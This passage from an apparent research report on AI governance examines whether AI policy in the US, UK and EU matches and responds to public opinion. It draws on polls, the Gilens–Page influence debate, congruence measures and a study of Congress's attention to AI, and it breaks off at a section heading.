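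### Voters, non-voters and people who sign petitions

Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) covers 2,840 registered Americans whose voting histories the polling firm checked against voter files rather than relying on their memories. Among those who had not voted in the 2024 general election, 50% wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, compared with 59% of those who had voted and 71% of those who had voted in a primary, where voters choose a party's candidates.

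The 21-point gap is much larger than anything in the Californian calculation, but it has little effect on the overall majority. Of the whole sample, 57% wanted significant regulation, and leaving out the non-voters raises that by only two points. Most of the difference seems to be between primary voters and everyone else. Verasight's figures on another question imply that primary voters were about a third of the sample. If so, about 50% of people who voted only in the general election wanted significant regulation, much the same as among non-voters.

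These are simple comparisons, and age may explain part of the gap. Older Americans are more likely to vote in primaries, and in Fox's May poll they were also more likely to want regulation. But the reason primary voters want regulation makes little difference to a legislator who fears losing a primary. Verasight concludes that polls of the general public may understate the pressure on politicians. Its sample doesn't include people who never registered, so it can't show what they think.

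The answers also show the effect of offering a middle option. Another 34% wanted some regulation, and 9% wanted a minimal amount. So 91% wanted at least some, but the majority that wanted a lot of regulation was much smaller than the 70% in California.

Primary voters also differed from other voters on who should be mainly responsible for AI safety. They were less likely than people who had not voted in a primary to name the companies (37% against 46%) and more likely to name an independent body (31% against 23%). The first difference is hard to interpret because "responsible" is as ambiguous here as it was in Fox's May poll. The second suggests that the most active voters want someone outside the industry to check its work.

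Diffusion's *UK Compass* surveyed about 2,800 British adults in December 2025 using similar methods and found six segments, several of which share names with the Californian ones. In the previous year, 57% of Alarmed Populists and 53% of Pragmatic Sceptics had signed a petition, and about a quarter of each had contacted their MP. Among Market Optimists, 45% had taken no political action. Diffusion takes this to mean that supporters of regulation will punish politicians who fail to deliver it, while opponents mostly won't take political action.

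These figures don't show how much Market Optimists and Alarmed Populists differ in political activity. If 45% of Market Optimists had done nothing, 55% had done something, which is close to the share of Alarmed Populists who had signed a petition. But the first figure counts any activity and the second counts only petitions, so the real gap could be wide or narrow. The British and Californian figures both cover political activity on any subject, so they show who tends to contact politicians but not who has contacted them about AI. Diffusion also reports that the 85% who want stronger laws are more politically active, and more likely to vote, than the 10% who prefer voluntary guidelines, which agrees with Verasight's American results.

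### Competence, independence and levels of government

Polls about trust often combine several different doubts. One person may think officials don't understand AI well enough to regulate it. Another may think officials understand it but do what AI companies want. A third may distrust Washington but trust the state government. Hiring more technical staff might reassure the first person but wouldn't reassure the other two.

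Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that in 2025, 44% of American adults had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or none. Effective regulation takes both competence and independence, and the answers don't show which one those with little or no trust thought was missing.

Diffusion has a similar problem with its British results. 80% of respondents expressed distrust in the government's ability to control AI, and only 18% expressed any trust. Diffusion writes that people consider the government competent enough but fear that the industry has captured it. Elsewhere, though, it suggests that distrustful voters may see the state as captured, inept or too distant, and a single question about ability can't show which of these views respondents hold.

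The evidence of doubts about independence is better. Diffusion cites a September 2025 poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 84% feared that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public interest. In Diffusion's own survey, independent regulators were the most popular institution tested, with a net favourability of +26 points. The AI Security Institute, a government team that tests advanced models, scored −8. Most of that difference may be due to unfamiliarity with the institute, since 54% had no opinion of it.

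Californians in the project's focus groups raised the same worry, asking whether AI companies were funding legislators' campaigns. Some wanted to ban lawmakers from holding shares in companies that AI affects. Focus groups can show how people explain their distrust, but twenty participants are too few to show how common each explanation is.

In California's survey, adults trusted their state government with AI more than the federal government, by 9 points. Stone describes Californians as trusting the state "far more than Washington", which overstates the gap. Only 36% of registered voters trusted the state on AI, including 42% of Black voters. The gap may also have reflected party more than level of government. California leans Democratic and had a Democratic governor in spring 2025, while the president was a Republican. A survey in a Republican state might have found the reverse.

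People's distrust of companies also depends on the task. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) polled 1,601 Californians in June and July 2025 and found that 59% did not trust companies to build and use AI in ways that protect their personal data. Yet Californians wanted industry to help establish safety guidelines, together with government, universities and civil society. The *California AI Compass*, whose survey closed about seven weeks before the Carnegie poll began, concludes that people do not trust industry to co-write the rules at all. The two results are easier to reconcile if people value the companies' knowledge but don't want them to have the final say.

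### Whom would people trust to run advanced AI?

Some researchers have asked people to compare institutions directly. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a standing panel run by RAND, a research organisation. They first asked respondents to rate, on a ten-point scale, how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. 48% chose 10, and 78% chose 6 or higher.

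Respondents were then asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. They could pick only one answer: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships.

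Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion, but it might equally mean that a person considered the whole list and trusted nobody on it. Respondents who chose it weren't rejecting oversight, since they could have said it was unnecessary. The wording is also a problem because operating an AI system is different from regulating one. A voter who wants the government to inspect frontier models may strongly oppose the government running them, and could sensibly have answered "none of the above".

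To see who chose what, Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit model. It estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of choosing an option instead of "none of the above":

*ln(P(option) ÷ P(none of the above)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …*

Here each *x* is a characteristic, such as how important someone considers monitoring, and each *b* is the size of its effect with the other characteristics held constant. For monitoring and the multinational partnership, *b* is 0.208 per point on the scale, so someone who rated monitoring at 10 instead of 5 had *e*^(5 × 0.208), or about 2.8, times the odds of choosing that partnership over "none of the above". The same difference multiplied the odds of choosing the US government by about 1.7 and cut the odds of choosing private firms by nearly 40%. People who cared more about monitoring were more inclined to trust governments, especially several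 working together, and less inclined to trust companies.

People who worried about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. Compared with people in households earning under $25,000, those in households earning $100,000 or more had about 2.9 times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above", and 2.2 times the odds of choosing a multinational one. Men's odds of choosing a public-private partnership were about 2.6 times women's, and the ratio was about the same for private firms.

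Partnerships are popular proposals among AI policy experts, but poorer people and women were more likely to choose "none of the above" instead. That answer could mean that they had no opinion, and so no preference about institutions to represent, or that they trusted none of the options, which is a fairly strong view that the usual proposals don't satisfy.

Fathom's spring 2026 survey asked Americans whom they trust to govern AI and included independent experts, an option missing from the RAND list. Independent experts came first with 71%, followed by technology companies with 61%, federal agencies with 51% and elected officials with 37%. The order was the same in all three waves of Fathom's polling, which began in 2024. Fathom wants third-party experts to have a larger role in oversight, so the result suits its proposals, but the British enthusiasm for independent regulators is consistent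 with it.

Americans trusted the government less than technology companies and non-governmental organisations to manage AI well before ChatGPT, according to GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance.

These rankings are awkward for democratic representation because the public least trusts elected officials, the only people on Fathom's list whom voters can remove. The public trusts independent experts most, but someone has to appoint them, and that would often be an elected official or a company. People who say they trust "independent experts" may have different experts in mind, or no one in particular. Nobody in Diffusion's British focus groups could name a person they trusted on AI when asked.

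### Why people demand rules from a government they distrust

Most people in Britain want stronger laws on AI from a government they don't trust to control it. Diffusion found that 85% want stronger laws and 80% distrust the government to control AI, so at least 65% must hold both views. Alarmed Populists are the extreme case, since only 3% trust the government on AI, yet at least 94% want stronger laws. The people who trust the government most are among the most relaxed about AI, such as British Market Optimists, 41% of whom trust it.

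In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues offer an explanation from economics. In their model, people grow up to be either civic or uncivic, and either kind can start a business. Each business produces something worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An uncivic owner also causes harm worth *e* to every member of society, for instance by polluting or selling dangerous goods, while a civic owner harms nobody. Officials come from the same population, and the uncivic ones demand bribes.

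If α is the share of civic people and there is no regulation, everybody starts a business and the average net benefit per person is roughly

*½ − (1 − α)e*

Suppose that half of the people are uncivic and that *e* is 2. Unregulated business then causes a net loss of ½ per person. Now suppose the state requires a licence, and every official is corrupt and sells licences for a bribe of ½. People whose business would produce less than ½ don't start one, so half as many businesses open. These businesses produce 3/8 per person and cause harm of ½, for a net loss of 1/8, a quarter of the loss without regulation. A voter who knew that every official was corrupt would therefore still have good reason to vote for licensing.

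The evidence comes mostly from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Across 57 countries, differences in how much people distrust each other account for about a third of the variation in the number of legal steps required to open a business. Aghion and colleagues also found that distrustful people are more likely to want government control over the economy, even when they believe the government is corrupt and ineffective. The link between distrust and actual regulation does not hold among poor countries, and causation probably runs both ways, since heavy regulation can discourage trust.

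None of this work was about AI, but the reasoning applies to AI fairly well. Ruth may suspect that her senator listens to lobbyists more than to her and still want outside testing of AI models, because she trusts unchecked companies even less. But the argument holds only if the law does at least some good. If companies wrote the testing rules and used them to keep out safer competitors, Ruth could end up worse off than with no law.

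*Does Political Trust Matter?* (Devine, 2024) combined 61 studies containing 329 estimates and more than 3.6 million observations. It found that people who trust political institutions were somewhat more likely to support government action in areas such as the environment. This finding alone would suggest that distrustful people are less likely to support AI laws.

Devine describes how several researchers argue that trust matters mainly when a policy requires people to give up something themselves, such as money or a principle. This may resolve the conflict, because people can support rules for AI companies without trusting the government much if they expect the burden to fall on the companies. Diffusion's British results fit this argument. Respondents opposed a national digital ID, which might give officials and companies more power to track them, by 51% to 35%, although 78% wanted the government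 to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems. Support for AI regulation could therefore weaken if legislators proposed rules that ordinary users noticed, such as requiring proof of age or identity to use a chatbot.

### Does distrust mobilise people or keep them at home?

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether distrustful citizens become "critical citizens", who protest, organise and demand better government, or decide that politics is pointless and withdraw. Devine calls this withdrawal "exit", a term borrowed from the economist Albert Hirschman.

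Devine's results suggest that distrust leads people to withdraw from politics. People with less political trust were less likely to vote, but they were no more likely to protest or join boycotts. The average correlation between trust and such informal participation was effectively zero (0.01). If distrust created critical citizens, more protest should make up for the lost votes. Kolczynska and Buerkner (2026) give a plausible reason for the lower turnout. They suggest that people need to believe the state will respond before taking part seems worthwhile.

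The effects are weak, however. Many of the correlations in Devine's analysis are below 0.1, which means each accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people. About 77% of the data come from surveys taken at a single moment, so low trust might keep people from voting, or staying out of politics might lower their trust.

California's Alarmed Populists are a clear exception to the pattern of low trust going with low participation. They trust government least among the four segments with a reported trust figure and feel largely powerless, but they register to vote, sign petitions and attend meetings at high rates. They are also older, and their age may affect their turnout more than their opinion of government does. Pragmatic Skeptics show the reverse combination, with more trust in government but less participation.

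*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, begins with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents who thought AI would replace jobs rather than create them were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. This held after adjusting for political views and social background, but the survey can't establish which came first.

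In experiments, 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States saw AI presented either as replacing labour or as creating it. Those who saw the first version reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with AI's future development. Because participants were assigned a version at random, the difference must come from the message. But the experiments measured what people said they would do just after seeing it, and a worker who actually loses a job may behave differently.

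The result is a problem for campaigners because job losses are among the public's biggest worries about AI. A campaign that warned of mass unemployment could persuade people that AI needs regulation but make them less inclined to act on that belief.

Distrustful people who do vote may choose different candidates. Devine found that they are slightly more likely to support parties that challenge the political mainstream. Diffusion argues that distrust divides British voters who worry about AI, with those who think the system can still be fixed moving to the Green Party and those who have given up on it moving to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Its own figures fit this poorly. Alarmed Populists, the least trusting segment, split almost evenly, with 28% for the Greens and 25% for Reform. Scotland had the largest swing to Reform of any region in the survey, but less extreme distrust than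 the East Midlands, where the swing was about half as large. British voters also rarely list AI among their priorities, so worries about the cost of living and immigration probably explain much more of the movement.

People's feeling that they have no influence may matter more than any particular complaint about government. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,000 American adults in which 49% felt they had no say at all in how companies and government develop and regulate AI, 30% felt they had not much, and 7% felt they had very much. Diffusion cites a 2024 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which trust in government was 47 points higher among people who felt they had a say than among those who did not. This is only a correlation, and people who already trust the government may be more inclined to think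 they have a say.

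## Congruence: whether AI policy matches what most people want

A person who feels she has no say over AI may still get the policies she wants, because the people in charge may happen to want them too. Congruence measures only whether policy and preferences match, and leaves the reason open. Matsusaka uses the simplest version to score the votes of state legislators:

*congruence = 1 if the vote matches what most constituents want, and 0 if it doesn't*

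The rate of congruence is the share of votes that match what the majority wants. If the policy is a number, such as a minimum wage, researchers can instead measure the distance between the actual figure and the one citizens prefer. Matsusaka's data cover 4,192 legislators' votes on laws that later went to a referendum, so each vote can be compared with the referendum result in the legislator's own district. The two matched 66% of the time, compared with about 50% if legislators had voted at random.

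### One rule, three answers

Louwerse and Andeweg explain that researchers have to decide whose actions or opinions to compare with the public's, and on what. These choices can completely change the answer. Suppose that 70% of a country's adults, like Ruth, want outside experts to test every new AI model before release, and that the law requires no such tests.

One measure of congruence compares what the majority wants with current policy. If most people want a rule that doesn't exist, policy is incongruent. This measure is easy to understand, but it gives the same score whether 51% or 95% of people want the rule.

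Another measure compares the average citizen with the average legislator. If both groups rate the testing rule from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour) and both average 5, congruence is perfect by this measure, even though there is still no law. Legislators who support testing in principle may disagree about who should do it, or a committee chair may never schedule a vote.

Averages can also hide large differences. Louwerse and Andeweg cite a Dutch example from 1971, when supporters of three religious parties averaged 3.76 on a 7-point abortion scale and the parties' members of parliament averaged 3.57. Almost 45% of the voters placed themselves at one of the two ends of the scale, but no members of parliament did. A legislature of moderates could match the public's average view on AI just as closely without having any members who wanted a ban or wanted to leave the companies alone.

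A researcher can also compare the public's ranked priorities with the text of a policy. Suppose people rank child safety first, jobs second, electricity bills third and outside testing fifth. A national AI plan that covered the first three would score well even if it never mentioned testing. A campaigner could therefore cite one measure to say that the government ignores the public on AI, and a minister could cite another to say that it shares the public's views and priorities.

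### Matching the majority without following it

Even a high rate of congruence would not show that the public has any influence. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence directly in a 2014 article. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. Gilens had estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income distribution and those at the 90th percentile, whose households received about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. He and his assistants then checked whether each change happened within four years.

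They also recorded which powerful interest groups took a side, giving half weight to groups that only somewhat favoured or opposed the change. If *F* is the weighted number in favour and *O* the weighted number opposed, then

*alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)*

The logarithms make the second group on a side matter more than the eleventh.

The preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when considered separately. But when Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the effect of average citizens almost vanished. With affluent citizens and interest groups held neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens wanted it. Raising support among the affluent from 20% to 80% increased the chance from 18% to 45%. Shifting interest groups from strong opposition by five groups to strong support increased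 it from 16% to 47%.

Average citizens still got many of the policies they wanted, because affluent citizens usually wanted them too. Gilens and Page called this "democracy by coincidence". Bashir (2015) points out in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that their main claim is therefore about what causes policy, not how often policy matches the preferences of the rich.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, went back to the same data and counted. Majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 89.6%. That left 185 on which one group could win at the other's expense:

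| Who favoured the change | Adopted | Not adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle but not the affluent | 20 | 58 | 26% |
| The affluent but not the middle | 40 | 67 | 37% |

The affluent got their way 98 times (40 changes adopted and 58 blocked) and the middle 87 times. This 53% to 47% split could easily be due to chance. The affluent had more success in getting new policies adopted, but this is far from domination. However, the count treats 51% and 90% support alike, so it could miss some of the influence that Gilens and Page were looking for.

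In the long debate that followed, Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent, even where the two groups' levels of support differ. Gilens replied that policy does not coincide with middle-class people's preferences often enough to satisfy them. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns answered that he and Gilens agree that people on middle incomes get what they want fairly often, and that getting it by coincidence can still be worrying.

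The most serious criticism is more recent and comes from Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Gilens's earlier work had looked only at proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points, and found an effect of 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. Enns simulated a country in which both groups had the same influence, 0.164 each, and analysed it in the same way. The results were almost the same as Gilens's, at 0.49 for the affluent and −0.01 for the poor.

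The reason is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears when the groups are combined. Selecting proposals on which the classes differ produces one set that the affluent like more and another that the poor like more. Within each set, proposals with more support among the poor are more likely to pass. But proposals in the set that the affluent like more pass more often overall, and they tend to have less support among the poor. Combining the sets therefore hides the effect of support among the poor on a proposal's chances.

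The 2014 article avoided this problem by using all 1,779 proposals, but it had another. Across proposals, the preferences of middle-income and affluent people have a correlation of 0.94, so a model can barely separate their effects. The data therefore can't settle whether the classes have equal influence. Enns found that the results depend heavily on how much of the similarity is attributed to polling error. When Enns simulated a country that followed only the preferences of the affluent and corrected for Simpson's paradox, the poor wrongly appeared to have influence as well.

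Enns therefore treated the public as a single group, whose preferences differ from those of interest groups. The preferences of the public and of interest groups predicted policy to a similar extent. The criticism therefore weakens the evidence that average citizens lack influence much more than the evidence that organised interests have it. The data don't cover the very rich, since a household at the 90th income percentile might be two Californian schoolteachers.

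Nobody could run this analysis on federal AI policy yet. It would take hundreds of poll questions on specific AI proposals, with answers broken down by income. Most questions asked in 2026 would have no four-year outcome until 2030. Congress has adopted so few AI proposals that almost every outcome would be non-adoption, leaving very little variation for a statistical model to explain. Researchers would also need the positions of the AI companies, which may disagree with one another, and some measure of what their founders and the largest political donors want. The analysis would still leave out decisions that companies make themselves, such as whether to train a more capable model.

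State legislation is more promising because it has enough variety for a statistical model. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. But each bill would need its own poll, and Matsusaka notes that surveys of a legislator's constituents on a specific law are rare.

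### American opinion and federal law

Polling suggests that AI policy in the United States is less strict than most people want. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026 surveyed 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters. Among the voters, 57% said the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Most Democrats (80%) and Republicans (61%) supported stricter government regulation.

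The 57% and 54% figures are the weaker evidence of incongruence, even though they come from questions that mention the government. They measure how people judge politicians, not which rules they prefer. Two voters may both criticise the president, one over job losses and the other over the risk of human extinction. Party loyalty also affects the answers, since only a third of Republicans criticised a Republican administration in this way. Support for stricter regulation is more informative because it crosses party lines, although "stricter" does not specify a rule.

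Federal law has not become much stricter. In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with the president under which auditors would assess the safety of their systems. The accord is voluntary and, according to Reuters, has no stated consequences for companies that don't comply. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that members of Congress had proposed safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports, but had not agreed on which to pass. Most voters want stricter rules and Congress has not passed any for frontier AI, so federal policy is incongruent on the majority measure.

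There are two reasons not to make too much of this result. First, a comparison with federal law leaves out the state AI laws that many Americans live under, though the administration is trying to override some of them. Second, American government is slow to adopt popular changes on any subject. In Gilens and Page's data, proposals that 80% of the public supported became policy within four years only about 43% of the time. Based on that record, AI regulation would have less than an even chance of becoming policy in that time, even with the clear majority support that polls show.

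The match on priorities is more mixed. The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026, and AP lists its aims as protecting children, preventing a surge in electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. Child safety was also the public's top priority in Fathom's survey, and data centres' effect on electricity bills is a common complaint. But the AP-NORC poll also found strong support for keeping AI under human control and for protecting workers. Neither is among the aims AP lists, although teaching people to use AI could be seen as a way to protect their jobs. The framework therefore matches public priorities fairly well on consumer issues but poorly on keeping AI under human control.

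### Do politicians disagree with the public?

Politicians might fail to regulate AI because they oppose regulation, or because they support it but can't agree on a law. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

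The 2023 sample contained slightly more Republicans than the 2022 one, so a change in party balance can't explain the increase in officials' support for regulating AI. But Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in support for any specific policy, such as tougher competition law or a tax on robots. Similarly, some members of the public want caution but have no settled view on who should write the rules.

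Across both surveys, 72% of officials favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules. They do not seem to have been more hostile to regulation than the public, but the two groups may differ on economic policy. Officials rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, by 58% to 24%, while most people in Fathom's later survey supported a public fund to share the wealth that AI creates. These are different proposals, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

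The evidence is old and comes from people with little power over frontier AI. Most of the officials thought their own government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54% did not feel informed enough to make them. Hatz and colleagues warn against applying the results to state or federal politicians.

More recently, in June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. But the country has more than 7,000 state legislators and 435 voting members of the House, and those who sign letters or join caucuses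 are not a random sample. Their actions show that support for regulation exists in both parties, but not that the average legislator shares the average citizen's view.

### A broken promise in Britain and looser rules in the EU

In Britain, the gap between AI policy and public preferences opened after Labour won the 2024 election. Its manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. About a year and a half after winning, the government had still not proposed an AI bill, according to *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025). The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had ruled out a single all-encompassing bill and preferred to look for specific areas that needed regulation.

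Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which polled 1,928 British adults in late 2025. Of these, 82% supported mandatory safety testing, and 89% wanted the government or regulators to have the power to halt the use of AI tools that cause harm. Since the government had not proposed the binding law it promised, policy on frontier AI was incongruent with majority opinion, as it was in the United States. The British case also shows why it matters when a researcher measures congruence. Louwerse and Andeweg note that a party may hold different positions at an election and in government. Comparing voters' views with Labour's manifesto would have shown a close match on AI, while comparing them with the law at the end of 2025 would have shown a wide gap.

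The European Union already had binding rules, but in late 2025 it was considering a package that would loosen parts of its AI Act and its data protection law. Parker writes that passing it would be the greatest reversal of digital rights in a generation, but her poll covers only Britain, so it cannot show what people in the EU think of the package. The best evidence here on EU citizens comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which German respondents clearly preferred safety to innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg see a mismatch between public preferences and the direction of policy. Looser rules would probably move the EU away from what Germans want. But congruence depends on where policy is, not which way it is moving, so an EU with a weakened AI Act could still be closer to what its citizens want than the United States, which has no equivalent law.

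### When a gap is not a failure

A politician could defend these gaps by saying that voters have more urgent concerns. Legislators have limited time, and if the public ranks AI far below inflation, a legislature that focuses on inflation is following the public's priorities even as it ignores the public's position on AI. Researchers who compare the legislature's priorities with the public's would count this as congruence.

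This defence was stronger in the United States before the November 2026 elections. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined two issues, so some of those voters may have cared only about noise from a data centre near their home, not about frontier models. People also tend to call an issue important when a pollster names it. Even so, American politicians can no longer safely assume that AI doesn't affect votes. The defence still works fairly well in Britain, where voters rarely list AI among their priorities.

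Another defence is that people ask for rules because they haven't had to think about the downsides. The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey did mention downsides, and 89% of respondents agreed that AI products should wait until they are proved safe "even if this slows things down". Almost three-quarters accepted restrictions or bans on some uses even if that meant losing economic benefits. Some people agree with almost any statement, which inflates such figures, but respondents were evidently not just agreeing with everything, since only 38% agreed that it is important to keep up with other countries if that means lighter rules. As in Fathom's survey, though, they did not have to imagine the downsides affecting them personally.

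Referendums come closer to a fair test because voters hear a campaign from both sides and then have to live with the result. The legislators Matsusaka studied still voted against the majority in their district's referendum results a third of the time. None of those laws concerned AI, but the figure suggests that gaps between politicians and the public can remain after people have heard the arguments.

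Some theories of democracy do not require policy to match majority opinion. Louwerse and Andeweg contrast a majoritarian tradition, in which policy should be what citizens would have chosen for themselves, with a consensual one, in which the legislature should reflect the range of citizens' views and then deliberate about the common good. In the consensual tradition, legislators may reject a popular AI law after hearing the arguments, as Burke would have wanted. But members of Congress have so far failed to agree on a frontier AI law, rather than weighing one and rejecting it, so the gap between American policy and public opinion is hard to defend as the result of deliberation.

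Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave the British government's reason early in 2025, saying that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. A trustee could reasonably take that view of a technology that changes every few months. But Labour had campaigned on a promise of binding rules, and the people who voted for the party on that basis had no chance to approve the change.

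## Responsiveness: whether policymakers follow public opinion on AI

AI policy could match public opinion without responding to it, which Gilens and Page call "democracy by coincidence." For example, Congress might require outside tests of frontier models because an AI agent had broken into a government system, or because large companies preferred one national rule to fifty state rules. To show responsiveness, a researcher has to find a change in public opinion, a later change in policy, and some reason to think the first caused the second.

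Public opinion on AI regulation may not have changed much. Most Americans already wanted more regulation in early 2026, and about the same share did that summer. Salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote, may have changed more. A politician who ignored a popular rule in 2024 and backs it in 2026 could be responding to voters who already wanted the rule but now care more about it.

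### How opinion could move policy

If politicians change position because they fear losing the next election, members of Congress in close seats should move towards the public's view more than members in safe ones. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) covers surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, where large majorities of both parties wanted a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. But researchers can't yet compare how members voted. In September, the Californian congressman Sam Liccardo said he had not seen a serious AI bill come to the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

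The threat is also weaker if voters don't know which party to punish. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, the largest such share for any policy area in the survey.

Voters can also change policy by replacing politicians, even if no politician changes position. If this is happening, new members should vote differently from the people they replaced, while returning members vote as before. This requires candidates to disagree about AI. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, collected more than 1,700 votes by state legislators on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. They found some evidence that Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills protecting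 consumers from AI, but no clear party divide on bills promoting economic development. Replacing Republicans with Democrats could therefore change some kinds of AI policy and hardly affect others. States were also less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was rising, so researchers who don't account for the economy could mistake its effects for those of a change in public opinion.

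Politicians act on what they believe voters want, and those beliefs may be wrong. On other issues, American state politicians have greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents are. Researchers could test for similar mistakes on AI by asking legislators what share of their constituents support an AI rule and comparing the answers with a poll. They could then give the poll results to a random half of the legislators to see whether correcting the mistake changes their votes.

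Surveys of officials on AI have asked what the officials themselves want, not what they think voters want. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in this way. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the congressional aides surveyed favoured a combination of federal and state AI rules. Aides read constituents' letters to Congress, so their idea of what voters want matters a great deal. But an aide can favour state rules without knowing whether constituents do. It is therefore still unknown how badly American legislators misjudge their voters on AI.

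### Does Congress follow the public's attention?

Policymakers have to pay attention to AI before they can respond to public opinion about it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether public attention to AI leads policymakers to pay attention to it. The data cover 2017 to 2019 and include 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of the 115th and 116th Congresses, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used lists of keywords to identify messages about innovation and the economy, ethics, or competition with other countries, and a message could fall into more than one category.

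Schiff then used vector autoregression, a method that predicts several things at once from their own recent past and each other's. With two weeks of history, the equation for Congress looks like this:

*Cₜ = a + b₁Cₜ₋₁ + b₂Cₜ₋₂ + c₁Pₜ₋₁ + c₂Pₜ₋₂ + d₁Nₜ₋₁ + d₂Nₜ₋₂ + error*

*C*, *P* and *N* are the numbers of messages about AI from Congress, the public and the newspaper, and *t* is the week. Members of Congress who tweeted about AI last week may well do so again this week, and the *b* terms account for that. The *c* terms measure whether the public's earlier tweets help predict Congress's messages beyond this. Schiff fitted similar equations for the public and the newspaper to check whether the influence runs the other way, and used the fitted equations to estimate what would follow a sudden jump in public tweets.

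Congress tweeted more about AI after a jump in public tweets about it, but a jump in Congress's tweets did not noticeably affect the public. Public attention accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. A simpler model, which compares the public and Congress within the same week, shows the size of the effect more clearly. The table shows how much more Congress tweeted when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of weekly variation. The p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least this large if there were none.

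| Subject of the tweets | Increase in Congress's tweets | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation and the economy | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 4% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public led Congress's attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but not to its ethical side. The effect was 0.46 extra tweets per week for innovation and 0.26 for ethics, a gap that chance could easily produce in data this sparse. The public may therefore have had some influence on Congress's attention to ethics that the study was too small to detect.

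The share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half over the three years, while the share among public tweets rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than the Twitter public must explain most of the change in Congress, perhaps academics and campaign groups. But people who tweet with an AI hashtag are probably keener on the technology than most people, so this doesn't show that the wider public was indifferent to ethics.

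Schiff also warns against treating the results as proof of causation. A product launch might draw the public's attention a few days before it draws Congress's, and the public would then appear to lead even if it had no influence on Congress. The study also measures how much people talked about AI, not what they wanted, so a senator who tweets more about AI after the public does may be disagreeing with public opinion.

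### An experiment on state legislators

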